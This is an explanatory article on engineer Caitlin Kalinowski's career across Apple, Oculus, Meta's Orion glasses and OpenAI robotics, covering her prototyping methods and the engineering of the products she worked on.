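# Caitlin Kalinowski's hardware career and the OpenAI robotics program she left

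## Who is Caitlin Kalinowski and what has she worked on?

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, announced on 7 March 2026 that she had resigned. She objected to how OpenAI had handled its agreement to run its AI models on the US Department of Defense's classified networks. In posts covered by Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she said the company had announced the deal before properly defining the limits on certain uses.

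Kalinowski is an American mechanical engineer and product designer with about twenty years in consumer electronics. She worked on MacBooks at Apple, virtual reality (VR) headsets at Oculus, and Orion at Meta. Orion is a prototype of augmented reality (AR) glasses, which overlay computer images on the wearer's view of the real world. She moved into robotics late in her career, at OpenAI. Press reports called her the company's head of robotics, a description OpenAI disputes. In August 2026 she joined Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models.

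### Education

Kalinowski grew up in New Hampshire with two academic parents, neither of them in science or engineering. Design World's *Women in Engineering* (2021) partly credits her career choice to her stepfather, an experimental physicist who told stories about his lab at Stanford. By her first year of high school, she knew she wanted to go into engineering.

She went to Stanford, but accounts differ on when she finished. Patton's *5 Powerful Female Engineers*, in the university's alumni magazine, lists her as '04. Her speaker biography for the technology conference HumanX, *Caitlin Kalinowski*, and her author page at Training magazine, *Caitlin Kallinowski*, both give a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering in 2007. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Caitlin Kalinowski* says she left after three years to work at OQO, a maker of pocket-sized computers, moved on to Apple, and then finished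 the degree while working there half-time, which fits both years. Alumni magazines usually print the class a student started with, so '04 is probably her original class and 2007 the year she graduated. The 2007 date rests on biographies she presumably supplied herself, but no other account contradicts it.

### The career line

Kalinowski's biography as a director of Axon Enterprise, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, gives the most detailed dates. VectorShift's *Caitlin Kalinowski* reproduces it. The table uses the biography's dates except for Facebook and Oculus, where other accounts are more precise.

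| Period | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Before Apple | OQO | The Model 02 pocket computer |
| October 2005 to January 2013 | Apple | Product design engineer; technical lead on MacBook Air and Mac Pro |
| February 2013 to 2014 | Facebook (now Meta) | Bluetooth beacons |
| 2014 to March 2022 | Oculus, under Facebook | Head of product design engineering, later head of VR hardware |
| March 2022 to July 2024 | Meta | Head of AR glasses hardware |
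| November 2024 to March 2026 | OpenAI | Member of technical staff, robotics and hardware |
| From August 2026 | Anthropic | Technical staff |

The start date at Apple is the least certain entry. In a May 2026 podcast interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Why we’re at the beginning of the AI hardware boom* (2026), Kalinowski said she worked there "between '07 and the end of 2012". Mobile World Live, reporting her move to OpenAI, gave close to six years, which matches her account but is more than a year shorter than the Axon version. She may be counting only her full-time work after her degree, which would reconcile the accounts, but that is a guess.

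Kalinowski joined Facebook in February 2013 and first worked on Bluetooth beacons, small transmitters that trigger location-based prompts on a phone. Her VR work began after Facebook bought Oculus in 2014. First Round Review's *Six Steps to Superior Product Prototyping*, an account of her working methods, dates her start at Oculus to that year. The "more than nine years" in VR that some news stories gave her covers her whole time at Facebook before the AR glasses, including her work on beacons.

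Her later jobs are better documented. Meta's *AR, augmented reality* (2023) gives her title as Head of AR Glasses Hardware and credits her with leading product design and integration on the Quest headset. She wrote in a LinkedIn post of 4 November 2024, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Meta Augmented Reality Vet Caitlin Kalinowski to Head Robotics Project*, that she was joining OpenAI "to lead robotics and consumer hardware". Her biographies list her formal title there as "member of technical staff", which AI companies give to people of very different seniority. The Chinese trade journalist 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, dated her move to Anthropic to August, but her job title there comes only from an anonymous digest, Daily News' *Former OpenAI Robotics Head Caitlin Kalinowski Joins Anthropic*.

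She has also sat on Axon's board since 2019. The company's 2026 proxy filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission lists her as a nominee for another term.

### What a hardware lead does

The title "product design engineer" is confusing because an industrial designer usually decides what a laptop looks like. The product design engineer fits the battery, circuit board, antennas and cables inside that shape and makes sure a factory can build the result. In her podcast interview, Kalinowski described the routine as prototyping, drawing every part in CAD (computer-aided design) software, checking that a supplier can make each part in quantity and to size, and putting the parts together. *Product Designer, Touch and Sensing Hardware*, another Apple engineer's summary of the job, also lists finding the causes of failures and working with overseas suppliers as production grows.

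Much of this work is unglamorous arithmetic. Kalinowski's example of a chore is the tolerance stack, which means working out whether seven parts will always fit together when each comes out slightly too thick or too thin. Suppose, for illustration, that each part may be off by 0.1 mm either way. In the worst case, which is very rare, the errors add up to 0.7 mm. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with 0.1 mm at three standard deviations, the spread grows only with the square root of the number of parts, and 99.7% of assemblies land within about 0.26 mm of the target. An engineer who makes ten prototypes will probably never see one outside that range, but about 2,700 in every million units would be, and any of those might have a lid that won't close.

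A hardware lead spends less time designing and more time settling disagreements. According to First Round Review, Kalinowski sets the product's must-haves before design starts, and the whole team agrees not to ship without them. She then talks to each specialist group separately to learn the reasons for its preferences and get its agreement, so that the big meeting only ratifies a decision. The lead also decides how much risk to take, which depends heavily on volume, because a company can repair a mistake in 100,000 units in ways it cannot in two million. Someone also has to tell the engineers to stop improving the product, since in her experience they never feel finished.

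AI researchers can change some code, run it, look at the result and change it again, possibly in the same afternoon. Kalinowski told her interviewer that hardware teams get to "compile our code" four or five times over the whole life of a project. After the last time, the parts are in customers' hands and can't be fixed with a download. The contrast is slightly overstated, since the largest AI training runs are also expensive and infrequent, but a lab can still patch a model a week after release. Hardware teams therefore test conservatively and hate late ideas, while researchers expect the plan to change, and Kalinowski said the two groups often misunderstand each other.

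### From prototype to mass production

The prototype build stages are the trial runs that take a product from first working model to mass production. Before the formal stages begin, engineers make loose prototypes, each meant to answer one question. Stanford Biodesign's *Prototyping Build v1* (2022) sorts these from least to most laborious as looks-like, feels-like, works-like and is-like. Engineers can use a foam block to test the shape and electronics wired together on a bench to test whether they work. Kalinowski uses off-the-shelf parts for these prototypes whenever she can, but the electronics must be something that could eventually fit inside the shape of the foam block, which she says younger companies sometimes miss.

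The first big formal build is the engineering validation test, or EVT. Kalinowski defines it as the first time the team assembles the product from final components and materials, with parts made on the production tools (such as the steel moulds into which a factory injects plastic) instead of in a machine shop. Some companies still use temporary tools at EVT.

Most consumer electronics companies then run a design validation test (DVT), in which engineers drop, heat, soak and wear out a larger batch and put units through regulatory approval. Next, in the production validation test (PVT), the factory builds the product on the real line at roughly production speed, and the company measures the yield, the share of units that pass inspection. If the yield is good enough, the factory increases volume and mass production begins. An early prototype build and perhaps one repeated stage bring the total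 to Kalinowski's four or five. Each extra round takes about three to five months.

Kalinowski says that by the engineering validation test (EVT), "your goal is to basically be done", though she concedes that teams rarely manage it. An example with invented details and prices shows why she still aims for this. A company making a kitchen speaker learns that people keep hitting the volume button by accident, so it must move the button 5 mm.

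- In the first month, the move costs an engineer's afternoon and a $40 3D print.
- After EVT the steel mould for the case exists, and reworking it costs $25,000 and five weeks. The circuit board sits right under the button, so a revised board adds $10,000, and the drop tests start over.
- Once mass production is running, the company pays the same $35,000 and also scraps 60,000 finished cases at $4 each. That makes $275,000, before counting the sales it loses while the line stands idle.

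Moving a button is equally easy in all three cases. The bill grows because more and more things depend on where the button is.

On the first Oculus Quest, Kalinowski's team cut the headset's tracking cameras from five to four to lower the price. Just before Christmas, around the engineering validation test (EVT), the head of computer vision told her that the headset could not determine its wearer's position. The two groups had read a tolerance of about 0.15 mm in the specification differently. The mechanical engineers thought a camera could be off by that much in either direction, while the vision lead took it as the limit on the whole range. Her team fixed the lower two cameras to each other on a rigid bracket and let the other two float, which gave the software one dependable pair to measure from.

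Kalinowski said the product still shipped on time and the new layout was better than the old one, though she wished they had caught the problem four months earlier. The change centred on a bracket, which helped. In the same interview, she estimated that replacing a lost die-cast part might take three months, but said losing a key chip forces "a catastrophic redesign", with a new board, new suppliers and a repeat of all the reliability tests.

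### Why an AI company would want her

Physical AI, or embodied AI, is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Kalinowski uses the term broadly and includes self-driving cars, drones and factory automation. Unlike a chatbot, which outputs text, a physical AI system has to turn camera images into motor movements near people it could hurt.

She says the labs are interested because they expect AI's gains in work "behind a keyboard" to level off at some point, and see the physical world as the next frontier. She gave no date and said nobody else has one either. This is an insider's impression of the mood in San Francisco, and her skills become more valuable if it is right. But the companies' behaviour fits it. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) described an interface for connecting AI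 models to laboratory equipment, which must have been under way before Kalinowski arrived that August. On the same day, Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models, released a robotic duck.

Some of what she knows carries over directly to robotics. A VR headset uses its cameras to work out its position, with a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), and a robot crossing a room needs to do the same. People also use headsets to control robots remotely (teleoperation), often to record training data.

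Kalinowski also has experience buying and manufacturing hardware, which software companies have little practice in. Robots need actuators, the motors that move their joints, and she said that getting one can take a month or two even for a prototype. Few American companies make good ones. She has worked for years with the Asian suppliers that make most such parts, and says openly that she helped move the engineering knowledge to Asia.

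She also called herself relatively new to robotics. That matters because she thinks humanoid robots are still advanced prototypes and the job for now is to show they work at all. Her record is strongest in the stage after that, making a working machine cheaper, safer and easier to build by the million. She doesn't expect 20 million robots within five years.

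## What did she build at Apple and Oculus, and how?

At Apple, Kalinowski worked on the first unibody MacBook Pro, the wedge-shaped MacBook Air and the cylindrical Mac Pro. At Oculus, she ran the engineering teams for the headsets from the original Rift to the Quest 2. Large teams built all of these products, and her part was mostly the engineering inside the case.

### Three Macs

Kalinowski told Lenny's Newsletter that she was "only a small part" of the Mac's rise. She was thermal lead on "the first MacBook Pro", a job that requires getting heat from the chips out of the case without a loud fan or an underside too hot for a lap. She later led work on successive versions of the MacBook Air and on the cylindrical Mac Pro.

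By "first," Kalinowski almost certainly meant the first unibody MacBook Pro, released in October 2008. Apple released the original MacBook Pro in January 2006, and she says she started in 2007. The introduction to the interview in Lenny's Newsletter credits her with helping to engineer the original unibody model.

Kalinowski worked on the wedge-shaped MacBook Air redesign of 2010, not the original that Steve Jobs pulled out of an envelope in January 2008. She remembers the original as a low-volume machine that proved Apple could cut a computer's case on computer-controlled milling machines. The redesign sold in much larger numbers.

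Her title on the Mac Pro was technical lead, but she moved to Facebook months before Apple unveiled the computer in June 2013, so other people finished it. She said she never worked directly on the notorious "butterfly" keyboard, whose keys jammed on dust. It first appeared in 2015, after she left Apple.

### How Apple carves a laptop from a block

A unibody is a computer enclosure machined from one block of aluminium instead of assembled from several parts. Kalinowski didn't invent the technique. EveryMac.com's *Aluminum Unibody MacBook Q&A* (2008) credits the MacBook's design to Apple's in-house industrial designers under Jonathan Ive, and the technique had already appeared on the first MacBook Air.

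At the launch on 14 October 2008, which ABC News' *Live Blog* (2008) covered, Ive explained what it replaced. The older MacBook Pro had a bottom case pressed from very thin aluminium, which added little stiffness. Most of the stiffness came from an internal frame of several plates welded together. According to AppleInsider's *Apple details new MacBook manufacturing process*, a separate top piece was screwed on over this frame, and plastic gaskets filled the gaps between parts that never lined up exactly.

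Ive described the new process using the Air's palm rest, and AppleInsider described it for the new MacBooks. Put together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. A press squeezes aluminium through a shaped opening to make a thick, flat sheet, and a saw cuts the sheet into blocks.
2. A machine drills locating holes, which later machines use to find exactly where the part is.
3. Coarse cutters take off most of the metal quickly. Ive called this the "noisy stage".
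4. Finer cutters open the holes for the keys and trackpad, scoop out a thumb notch at the front edge and carve the inside into pockets and mounting points. AppleInsider counted 13 separate milling operations.
5. Lasers pierce the speaker grille. They also drill a thinned patch of the front edge with holes so small that the metal looks solid until the sleep light behind it comes on.
6. Workers or machines round and polish the edges, blast the surface to a matt finish and anodise it, which means growing a hard oxide layer in an electrochemical bath.

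The milled frame is stiffer because a flat plate's resistance to bending rises with the cube of its thickness. Two stacked 1 mm plates that can slide against each other are twice as stiff as one, while a single 2 mm plate, with the same amount of metal, is eight times as stiff. The older frame, held together by welds and screws, falls somewhere between the two. Milling also lets the engineers leave tall, narrow ribs where the load falls and very little metal elsewhere, so the laptop can be thinner without flexing.

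Having fewer parts also helps, and TechRadar's *7 things you should know about the MacBook's magnificent unibody* reported that the design cut the number by nearly half. But an assembly of many parts has some slack that an engineer can use to hide small errors. Core77's *Two kinds of Macs* presented the argument that Apple had to mill the unibody because one part doing many jobs has to be accurate to the micron, a thousandth of a millimetre.

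Machining also wasted metal. Ive said the Air's palm rest began as a slab of more than 2.5 pounds (1.1 kg) and ended at less than a quarter of a pound, so machining cut away at least 90% of the slab. Apple recycled the chips, which recovers the aluminium but not the energy used to remelt it or the hours spent cutting it.

Those hours are probably the bigger cost. Apple doesn't seem to have published how long one case takes, so the figures here are invented. If each case needed 30 minutes of cutting and a machine ran 20 hours a day, one machine would make 40 cases a day, and a factory making 20,000 a day would need 500 machines. At 10 minutes a case, it would need 167.

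The cost didn't put off Apple, which announced in *New MacBook Family Redefines Notebook Design* (2008) that the entry price for features such as an all-metal case had fallen by $700. Kalinowski recalled that some features no longer made sense on the Air because the team was machining its case, and that the team dropped the ambient light sensor to save weight and size.

Apple changed the method for a cheap laptop only in March 2026, when it introduced the MacBook Neo (Apple, 2026). Molly Anderson of Apple told reporters that the company now presses the aluminium close to its final shape with heat and pressure and mills only the details. AppleInsider quoted her as saying this saved "a huge amount of the machining cycle time", and 9to5Mac quoted Apple's figure of 50% less aluminium than traditional machining. But Anderson also said the new process won't necessarily replace milling on expensive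 models, according to iClarified's *How Apple Built the $599 MacBook Neo Without Resorting to Plastic* (2026).

### The Oculus headsets

Kalinowski said in an interview on Meta's website (Meta, 2023) that the company had shipped "six or seven" VR products. The Rift, its Touch controllers, the Go, the Quest, the Rift S and the Quest 2 make six. The seventh may be the Quest Pro, which came out in October 2022, seven months after she had moved to AR glasses. A headset can take up to three years to develop, according to Meta's *Meet Caitlin K, Director of VR Hardware for Reality Labs* (2019), so much of the Pro's engineering was probably done under her. The claim in Lenny's Newsletter that she led the teams for "every generation" of the Quest is too broad, since the Quest 3 followed in 2023.

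*Five Years of VR* (Dingman, 2021), an oral history that Facebook published, is the fullest account of who did what. It is favourable to its subject, but the engineers in it are quite frank about mistakes. Peter Bristol led the industrial design. Atman Binstock started the programme that became Touch, and Oskar Linde, a computer vision engineer, wrote the first outline of the Quest's requirements. Kalinowski's teams had to turn such plans into products a factory could build.

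The Rift, released in March 2016, tracked the wearer's head using an external sensor that detected infrared lights on the headset. The lights were bare on the prototype, but Oculus wanted the finished product to feel more like clothing, so the team decided to cover them with fabric. The fabric had to let infrared light through at steep angles as well as straight ahead. No supplier could promise this, and the engineers had to develop their own measuring tools.

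Kalinowski thought the fabric made the Rift look and feel premium, and credited Bristol's team. In hindsight, with the Quest 2 succeeding without any fabric, Binstock said the cover "probably wasn't worth the time and effort". That seems right, since Kalinowski's own rule is to spend early effort on the few things a product can't ship without, and the Rift would have worked in bare plastic.

The Touch controllers were probably the best thing Oculus made in those years, but they arrived in December 2016, nine months after the Rift headset. Early buyers got an Xbox gamepad instead. Kalinowski said she wasn't sure everyone had realised that the controllers needed to be ready at launch.

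Fit was a large part of the work on the Go, a $199 headset released in 2018. Marie Claire's *Can Women Make Virtual Reality Mainstream?* described how a team member named Hung complained about the headset, and male colleagues replied that other people probably didn't mind. Hung then asked hundreds of women at Facebook's campus to try it on, and measured their faces and the size of their hair in braids, ponytails and topknots. The data showed that the strap material and lens position needed to change, and the men came to agree. The final Go had a strap with room for a ponytail.

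The Quest went on sale in May 2019. It needed no computer or external sensor, because its own cameras watched the room. Dingman's interviewees recalled several close calls:

- Early controllers had a trackpad where the Rift's had a thumbstick. About 70% of the developers at one meeting said this would force them to rework their games, and Oculus put the thumbsticks back.
- Linde's hand reached almost 30 g of acceleration in the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, while the motion sensor in the controller could only measure up to 16 g. The team had to swap the sensor.
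- The magnetic battery door on the finished controllers kept coming off in people's hands, and the next model had a different one.

Linde also remembered specifying a tolerance of under 20 micrometres for the cameras' optical centres, and thought this rigour had prevented later trouble. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.15 mm camera tolerance that Kalinowski's team and the vision group interpreted differently. Linde may have meant the alignment of lens and sensor inside each camera, while Kalinowski may have meant the position of the cameras in the headset.

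### The Quest 2 and the price of a lower price

Kalinowski told Dingman that price was "the most important feature of Quest 2", and she said in 2026 that reaching that price required redesigning essentially the whole product. The published specifications of the two headsets show some of what changed.

| | Quest (2019) | Quest 2 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $399 | $299 |
| Weight | 571 g | 503 g |
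| Display | Two OLED panels, 1440 × 1600 pixels per eye | One LCD panel, 1832 × 1920 pixels per eye |
| Lens spacing | Slider, about 58 to 72 mm | Three settings: 58, 63 and 68 mm |
| Processor | Snapdragon 835 | Snapdragon XR2 |
| Memory | 4 GB | 6 GB |
| Strap | Semi-rigid | Soft fabric |

The Quest 2 saved money by replacing the first Quest's two display panels with one, which also allowed about 50% more pixels. On the first Quest, each panel moved sideways with its lens to suit the distance between the wearer's eyes. A single panel can't do that, so the Quest 2's lenses slide in front of a fixed screen, and only to three positions. Someone whose eyes are 72 mm apart could set the first headset correctly but not the second. Kalinowski argued in her 2023 interview that a wearable product fails if it doesn't fit all sorts of people, but with the Quest 2 her organisation accepted a worse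 fit for some in return for a price that many more could afford.

The picture is still coarse. A width of 1,832 pixels across a view of roughly 90 degrees works out to about 20 pixels per degree, while a person with good eyesight can make out about 60. Kalinowski considers pixels per degree one of the key numbers in VR, and said in 2026 that mass-produced headsets were "not even close" to the sharpness of a MacBook screen.

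Heat is a problem in a headset because the electronics sit in a closed box strapped to someone's face. The Quest 2's battery holds about 14 watt-hours and lasts two to three hours, so the headset uses roughly 5 to 7 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. A faster chip tends to produce more heat, and a fan to remove it adds weight, noise and cost.

The designers saved 68 g overall, partly by making the frame lighter. Anna Kozminski, who managed the tracking software's schedule, said the lighter frame left some of the sensors "floating". A slight shift in a camera can break the tracking, so the software had more to correct.

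The soft strap also cut weight, but it doesn't support the front of the headset as well as a stiff one. Facebook sold a firmer strap separately for $49. Rangaprabhu Parthasarathy, the product manager, presented this as giving people a choice, since no single strap suits everyone. That's true, but selling the firmer strap separately also kept part of the cost of a comfortable headset out of the advertised price.

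Kalinowski said the cost-cutting included removing cameras. The Quest and Quest 2 both shipped with four, so she probably meant the earlier cut from five to four on the first Quest.

Selling the Quest 2 at a lower price worked, at least for sales. Dingman reported that customers had adopted it faster than any earlier Oculus headset, and Kalinowski believes it became the best-selling VR headset ever. But in July 2021 Facebook recalled the foam face pads of about four million headsets after thousands of reports of skin irritation. A year later, after Kalinowski had moved to AR, Meta raised the price by $100, back to the first Quest's launch price, and blamed higher costs.

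VR as a whole has disappointed her. She expected it to be big, or she wouldn't have worked at Oculus, but she now calls VR gaming "kind of a niche". She thinks the reason may be that it's hard to be with other people when something covers your face. She rarely uses VR herself.

### How she prototypes

In February 2017, First Round Review described Kalinowski's method as six steps that follow two decisions. The team first agrees on the product's must-haves. For the Rift, these were "presence", the feeling of being in the virtual scene, and a comfortable fit on a wide range of adult faces.

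Kalinowski then decides how much caution the product needs. On a cautious project, she has engineers challenge each other's assumptions, down to whether the battery has room to swell and whether a supplier has switched to a cheaper material three months into production. On a fast project, she asks them to rank their worries on a page, tears off everything below the fifth, and hands back the rest.

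The first step is to do the most work at the start. Kalinowski took this from Doug Field, a former Apple vice president, who observed that most teams' effort peaks just before shipping, when changes are most dangerous. The second is to begin with the hardest problem. In 2026 she gave the example of a laptop whose cables had to pass through the hinge. The engineer in charge worked out whether they would fit before finalising the hinge, though many people would have started by drawing the screen because they already knew how to do that.

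She then brings in the other hard problems one at a time. The Touch team first settled the controller's general shape, while testing the electronics and sensors in separate prototypes. The engineers combined the two only once they understood how much space they had.

The fourth step is to keep prototypes ugly, so that nobody important gets attached to one too early. Some of the Touch models were a plastic tube with putty stuck on, and Bristol's designers made hundreds from clay, crumpled paper and foam. The controllers had to fit hands from the smallest 5% of women's to the largest 5% of men's without blocking the infrared lights. By the engineering validation test (EVT), only the diameter of the outer ring needed a small change. She guards early price estimates for the same reason, because people believe a number for a year once it appears on a slide.

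The fifth and sixth steps are to let each specialist team argue for its own ideal, and then to negotiate a compromise. In her example, the Mac Pro, the industrial designers wanted a narrow cylinder, which required a narrow heat sink, the block of metal that draws heat off the chips. A smaller heat sink needs more airflow, which makes more noise. So one group pushed for a small diameter, another for cooling and a third for quiet, and she thinks this made the product better.

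The Mac Pro turned out to be an unlucky example. Two months after the interview appeared, Apple executives told reporters that the machine's thermal design had limited their options for upgrading it. Its cooling suited two moderate graphics chips, but the industry had moved towards single, much hotter ones. Apple had barely updated the machine since 2013 and went back to a conventional tower in 2019. Each team had presumably defended its goal well, but a method built on competing advocates can easily miss a need that nobody is assigned to defend. In this case, nobody seems to have had the job of leaving room for a hotter chip three years later.

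If four attempts at a problem give similar results and all are far from the goal, Kalinowski concludes that an assumption is wrong and starts over. On the Mac Pro, the heat sink and inner enclosure were meant to be a single piece of aluminium. The team kept trying to make it work until a colleague, Matt Casebolt, stopped the effort and split the design into two pieces, which disappointed the industrial designers.

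Uneasy engineers are a warning sign of stopping too early. They may not volunteer bad news, so she asks what worries them and acts on the answer. Near the ship date she refuses almost every fix. A new material chosen a few weeks before launch, for example, might leak or fail the drop test. Remaining flaws go on a list for the next product.

Her list of six steps has varied. In a later talk, written up by Mind the Product, she presented six principles, with the must-haves first. Most of the evidence for the method comes from stories she chose to tell, and the method didn't catch the misread camera tolerance on the Quest until EVT.

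### What she added in 2026

Kalinowski gave much the same advice in the May 2026 interview, with more emphasis on numbers. She said a team that starts building a $300 product and learns halfway through that it must cost $150 has wasted most of its early work. She admires engineers who put a figure on trade-offs, such as how much it is worth spending to save a gram, because the decisions are then nearly automatic.

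She also said the parts people touch most deserve far more attempts than the rest. On a laptop, that means the trackpad, then the keyboard. She tells teams to do any task they know about immediately, even if the schedule allows more time, because they will need that time for a surprise two days later. She learned this at Apple from Kate Bergeron and Shelly Goldberg.

She was newly worried about the supply of memory. Data centres were buying so much that she was advising hardware start-ups to stock up if they could afford it. She thought prices would probably double but couldn't say when.

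She was also frustrated with AI as a design tool. It helped her with planning, spreadsheets and research on competing products, but in May she thought it was only beginning to be able to do CAD. It could generate surfaces and point clouds, but engineers need solid parts with exact dimensions. She thought producing those might take new kinds of models that account for weight, friction and contact.

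Training data is another obstacle, because a company's CAD files are among its most valuable secrets and it has little reason to share them with an AI lab. Kalinowski expects hobbyists to get useful tools first. A hobbyist who wants a faster drone than a friend's doesn't much care who sees the drawings.

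## How did Meta's Orion glasses work, and what was her part in them?

Orion consists of see-through glasses, a pocket computer that Meta calls the compute puck, and a wristband that detects small finger movements. Kalinowski ran hardware for Meta's AR glasses from March 2022 until July 2024, two months before Mark Zuckerberg unveiled Orion on 25 September 2024. Meta had chosen the unusual lens material before she took over. Her team's main job was probably to make the new parts work together in a frame light enough to wear.

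Meta's launch post, *Orion*, gave the glasses' field of view and materials. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave most of the other figures in two interviews. One was Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024). The other was a video by the reviewer Norman Chan, which Road to VR summarised in *Meta Orion Interview Dives Deep Into Details Like Resolution, Battery Life*.

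| Feature | Orion |
|---|---|
| Weight of the glasses | 98 g |
| Field of view | About 70°, measured diagonally |
| Sharpness | 13 pixels per degree |
| Brightness at the eye | 300 to 400 nits |
| Battery life of the glasses | Two to three hours |
| Lenses | Silicon carbide |
| Frame | Magnesium |
| Reported cost | About $10,000 a pair |

Most of these numbers come from Meta. According to the optics blog post *Meta Orion AR Glasses (Pt. 1 Waveguides)* (2024), Meta seemed to have invited general technology reporters and influencers to its demonstrations, but not the AR specialists who might have been harder to please.

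### From the puck to the eye

If the wearer places a virtual television on a real wall, it has to stay there when the wearer's head moves, so the glasses must track their own position. They do this using SLAM, as VR headsets do, with four outward-facing cameras and a set of motion sensors. Jinsong Yu, who led Orion's software, explained the next steps in a conference talk, *Developing Meta's Orion AR Glasses*. The glasses send their position to the puck, which is roughly an Android phone without a screen. The puck runs the app and draws the television as it would look from that position.

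The puck then compresses the picture and sends it to the glasses over a customised form of Wi-Fi 6, in bursts that save power and reduce heat. The range is about 10 feet (3 m). Meta explained at a chip conference that one processor in the glasses decompresses the video and passes it to two display chips, one for each eye (ServeTheHome, *Meta Talks World-Lock Rendering for AR/MR at Hot Chips 2025*, 2025).

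By then the picture is slightly out of date. If the wearer's head is turning at 100 degrees a second and the picture is 30 milliseconds old (both figures are invented), the television will appear 3 degrees out of place, or about 10 cm on a wall 2 m away. To correct this, the display chips shift the picture to match the latest head position 90 times a second, a process engineers call reprojection. The puck sends new pictures less often than that because the radio uses so much power.

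Tiny projectors at the front of the glasses' arms turn the picture into light using microLEDs, microscopic lamps that each light up part of the image. In Meta's engineering post *Zero to One*, the display engineer Mike Yee said that neighbouring pixels are hundreds of microns apart on a television and tens of microns on a phone, but had to be less than ten microns apart on Orion.

The light then enters the waveguide, a transparent plate that carries it across the lens and into the eye. A grating, a pattern of microscopic ridges, bends the light into the plate at a slant. The light bounces between the plate's two surfaces until another grating lets it out in front of the pupil.

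Orion's projectors produce hundreds of thousands of nits, the unit of screen brightness, but only 300 to 400 reach the eye. If the projectors produced 350,000 nits, that would be about one part in a thousand. This is bright enough indoors, but Road to VR estimated that a wearer would need around 3,000 nits outside on a bright day. Meta's launch post listed outdoor use among the attractions of AR glasses, but Orion wasn't yet bright enough for it.

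### Fitting a wide view into 98 grams

A wide view is difficult mainly because a thin plate can trap light only within a certain range of angles. Light from each point in the picture travels through the plate at its own angle, so a wider picture needs a wider range.

Light stays inside the plate if it hits the surface at a large enough angle from the perpendicular. The sine of the smallest angle that works is 1/n, where n is the refractive index, a measure of how strongly the material bends light. That angle is 34° for glass with an index of 1.8, and 22° for silicon carbide with an index of 2.7. The angle also has an upper limit, because light travelling almost parallel to the plate hits the exit grating too rarely to give an even picture.

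With an upper limit of 75°, the widest view V that one plate can carry in one direction, in a single colour, is given by:

2 sin(V/2) = n sin 75° − 1

Colour makes the problem worse. A grating bends red light more than blue, so the red and blue pictures occupy different ranges of angles, and both have to fit. The table compares this simplified calculation, using blue light at 460 nanometres and red at 630, with the number of plates Meta's engineers thought they needed.

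| Material | Refractive index | Widest view, one colour | Widest view, full colour | Plates per lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 1.8 | 43° | 18° | Three |
| Lithium niobate | 2.3 | 75° | 42° | Two, perhaps one |
| Silicon carbide | 2.7 | 107° | 63° | One |

Orion's field of view is 70° from corner to corner, which is about 58° across if the picture has the 4:3 shape of an old television. Of the three materials, only silicon carbide can carry a full-colour image that wide in one plate.

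Giuseppe Calafiore, who led the waveguide work, gave the plate counts in Meta's *Crystal Clear*. He said three glass plates per lens were too heavy and thick, and the factory would have had to align them perfectly. The glass also produced streaks of colour from stray light, and the optical scientist Pasqual Rivera compared wearing that version to being in a disco.

Silicon carbide is normally used in electronics, such as the power chips of electric cars, and is green or even black. In 2019 Meta and its suppliers found that a very pure form is transparent. It also conducts heat better than glass.

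A wider view also needs more pixels. Doubling its width and height at the same sharpness takes four times as many pixels and about four times as much light. Orion has 13 pixels per degree, fewer than the Quest 2. Meta also showed a version with 26, but its picture was dimmer. Reaching Meta's target of 30 over the same view would take projectors with more than five times as many pixels as Orion's.

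Apps can't use the whole view either. Yu said they leave a margin at the edges because a small turn of the head would otherwise cut off part of the television.

More pixels and computing produce more heat, and glasses have no room for a fan. TechInsights' *Meta Innovates in Data Processing for AR Glasses* (2026) put the power available in the glasses at about a tenth of what a smartphone's chips use. Yu said Meta spread the computing over 11 small custom chips because one big chip would have created a hot spot. Meta also designed circuits that cut the power needed for SLAM and for hand and eye tracking from hundreds of milliwatts to a few dozen.

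The glasses process their camera images themselves instead of leaving all the computing to the puck, because Yu's team calculated that transmitting all the images would take more power. Even though the glasses send little data, the radio chip is their hottest part.

Meta said the frame also had to keep the optics aligned to within a tenth of the thickness of a hair. It chose magnesium because the metal is light, stiff and conducts heat well. The glasses detect when the frame expands in a warm room and adjust the picture. Bosworth said that building something twice the size would have been four times easier, but Zuckerberg wouldn't allow it. At 98 g, Orion is still about three times as heavy as a pair of Ray-Ban Aviators.

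### From the wrist back to the glasses

To change the channel on the virtual television, the wearer looks at a button and taps a finger against the thumb.

The glasses track the wearer's gaze by lighting the eye with tiny infrared lamps on the lens and photographing the reflections with inward-facing cameras. The wires to the lamps run in an irregular pattern, which Chan found almost impossible to see. When the wearer looks at a button, it lights up.

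The wristband detects the tap using electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles. When the finger moves, forearm muscles produce signals of a few millionths of a volt at the skin. Sensors in the band pick these up, and a small AI model on the band identifies the gesture. The band then sends the glasses a short message that the wearer has tapped. The app on the puck changes the channel, and the puck sends the new picture to the glasses.

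Yu said the difficult part was shrinking the AI model, because the band should last 18 hours on a battery the size of a watch's. Meta got the technology by buying the start-up CTRL-labs in 2019.

The wristband lets people use the glasses with a hand in a pocket, which is less embarrassing than gesturing in the air. Stratechery's interviewer said it worked flawlessly, but wanted a BlackBerry-style keyboard on the puck for longer messages. Orion also takes spoken commands, so the wearer could ask for another channel.

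The puck's developers recalled in Meta's *Orion's Compute Puck* that it began as a neckband wired to the glasses. Later they wanted it to film the wearer for holographic calls or double as a game controller. The sensors for these uses are still inside but switched off. Rahul Prasad, a product director, said a phone couldn't do the puck's job because the work would drain the phone's battery.

### What Kalinowski inherited

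The research behind Orion goes back to about 2014, but the design of the finished glasses must be later than July 2020, when Meta chose silicon carbide. Zuckerberg said in the launch video that he had started assembling the team about a decade earlier. Calafiore joined in 2016, and the chip team followed in 2017. The company announced in 2019 that it was building AR glasses, and in October 2021 Zuckerberg gave their code name as Project Nazare.

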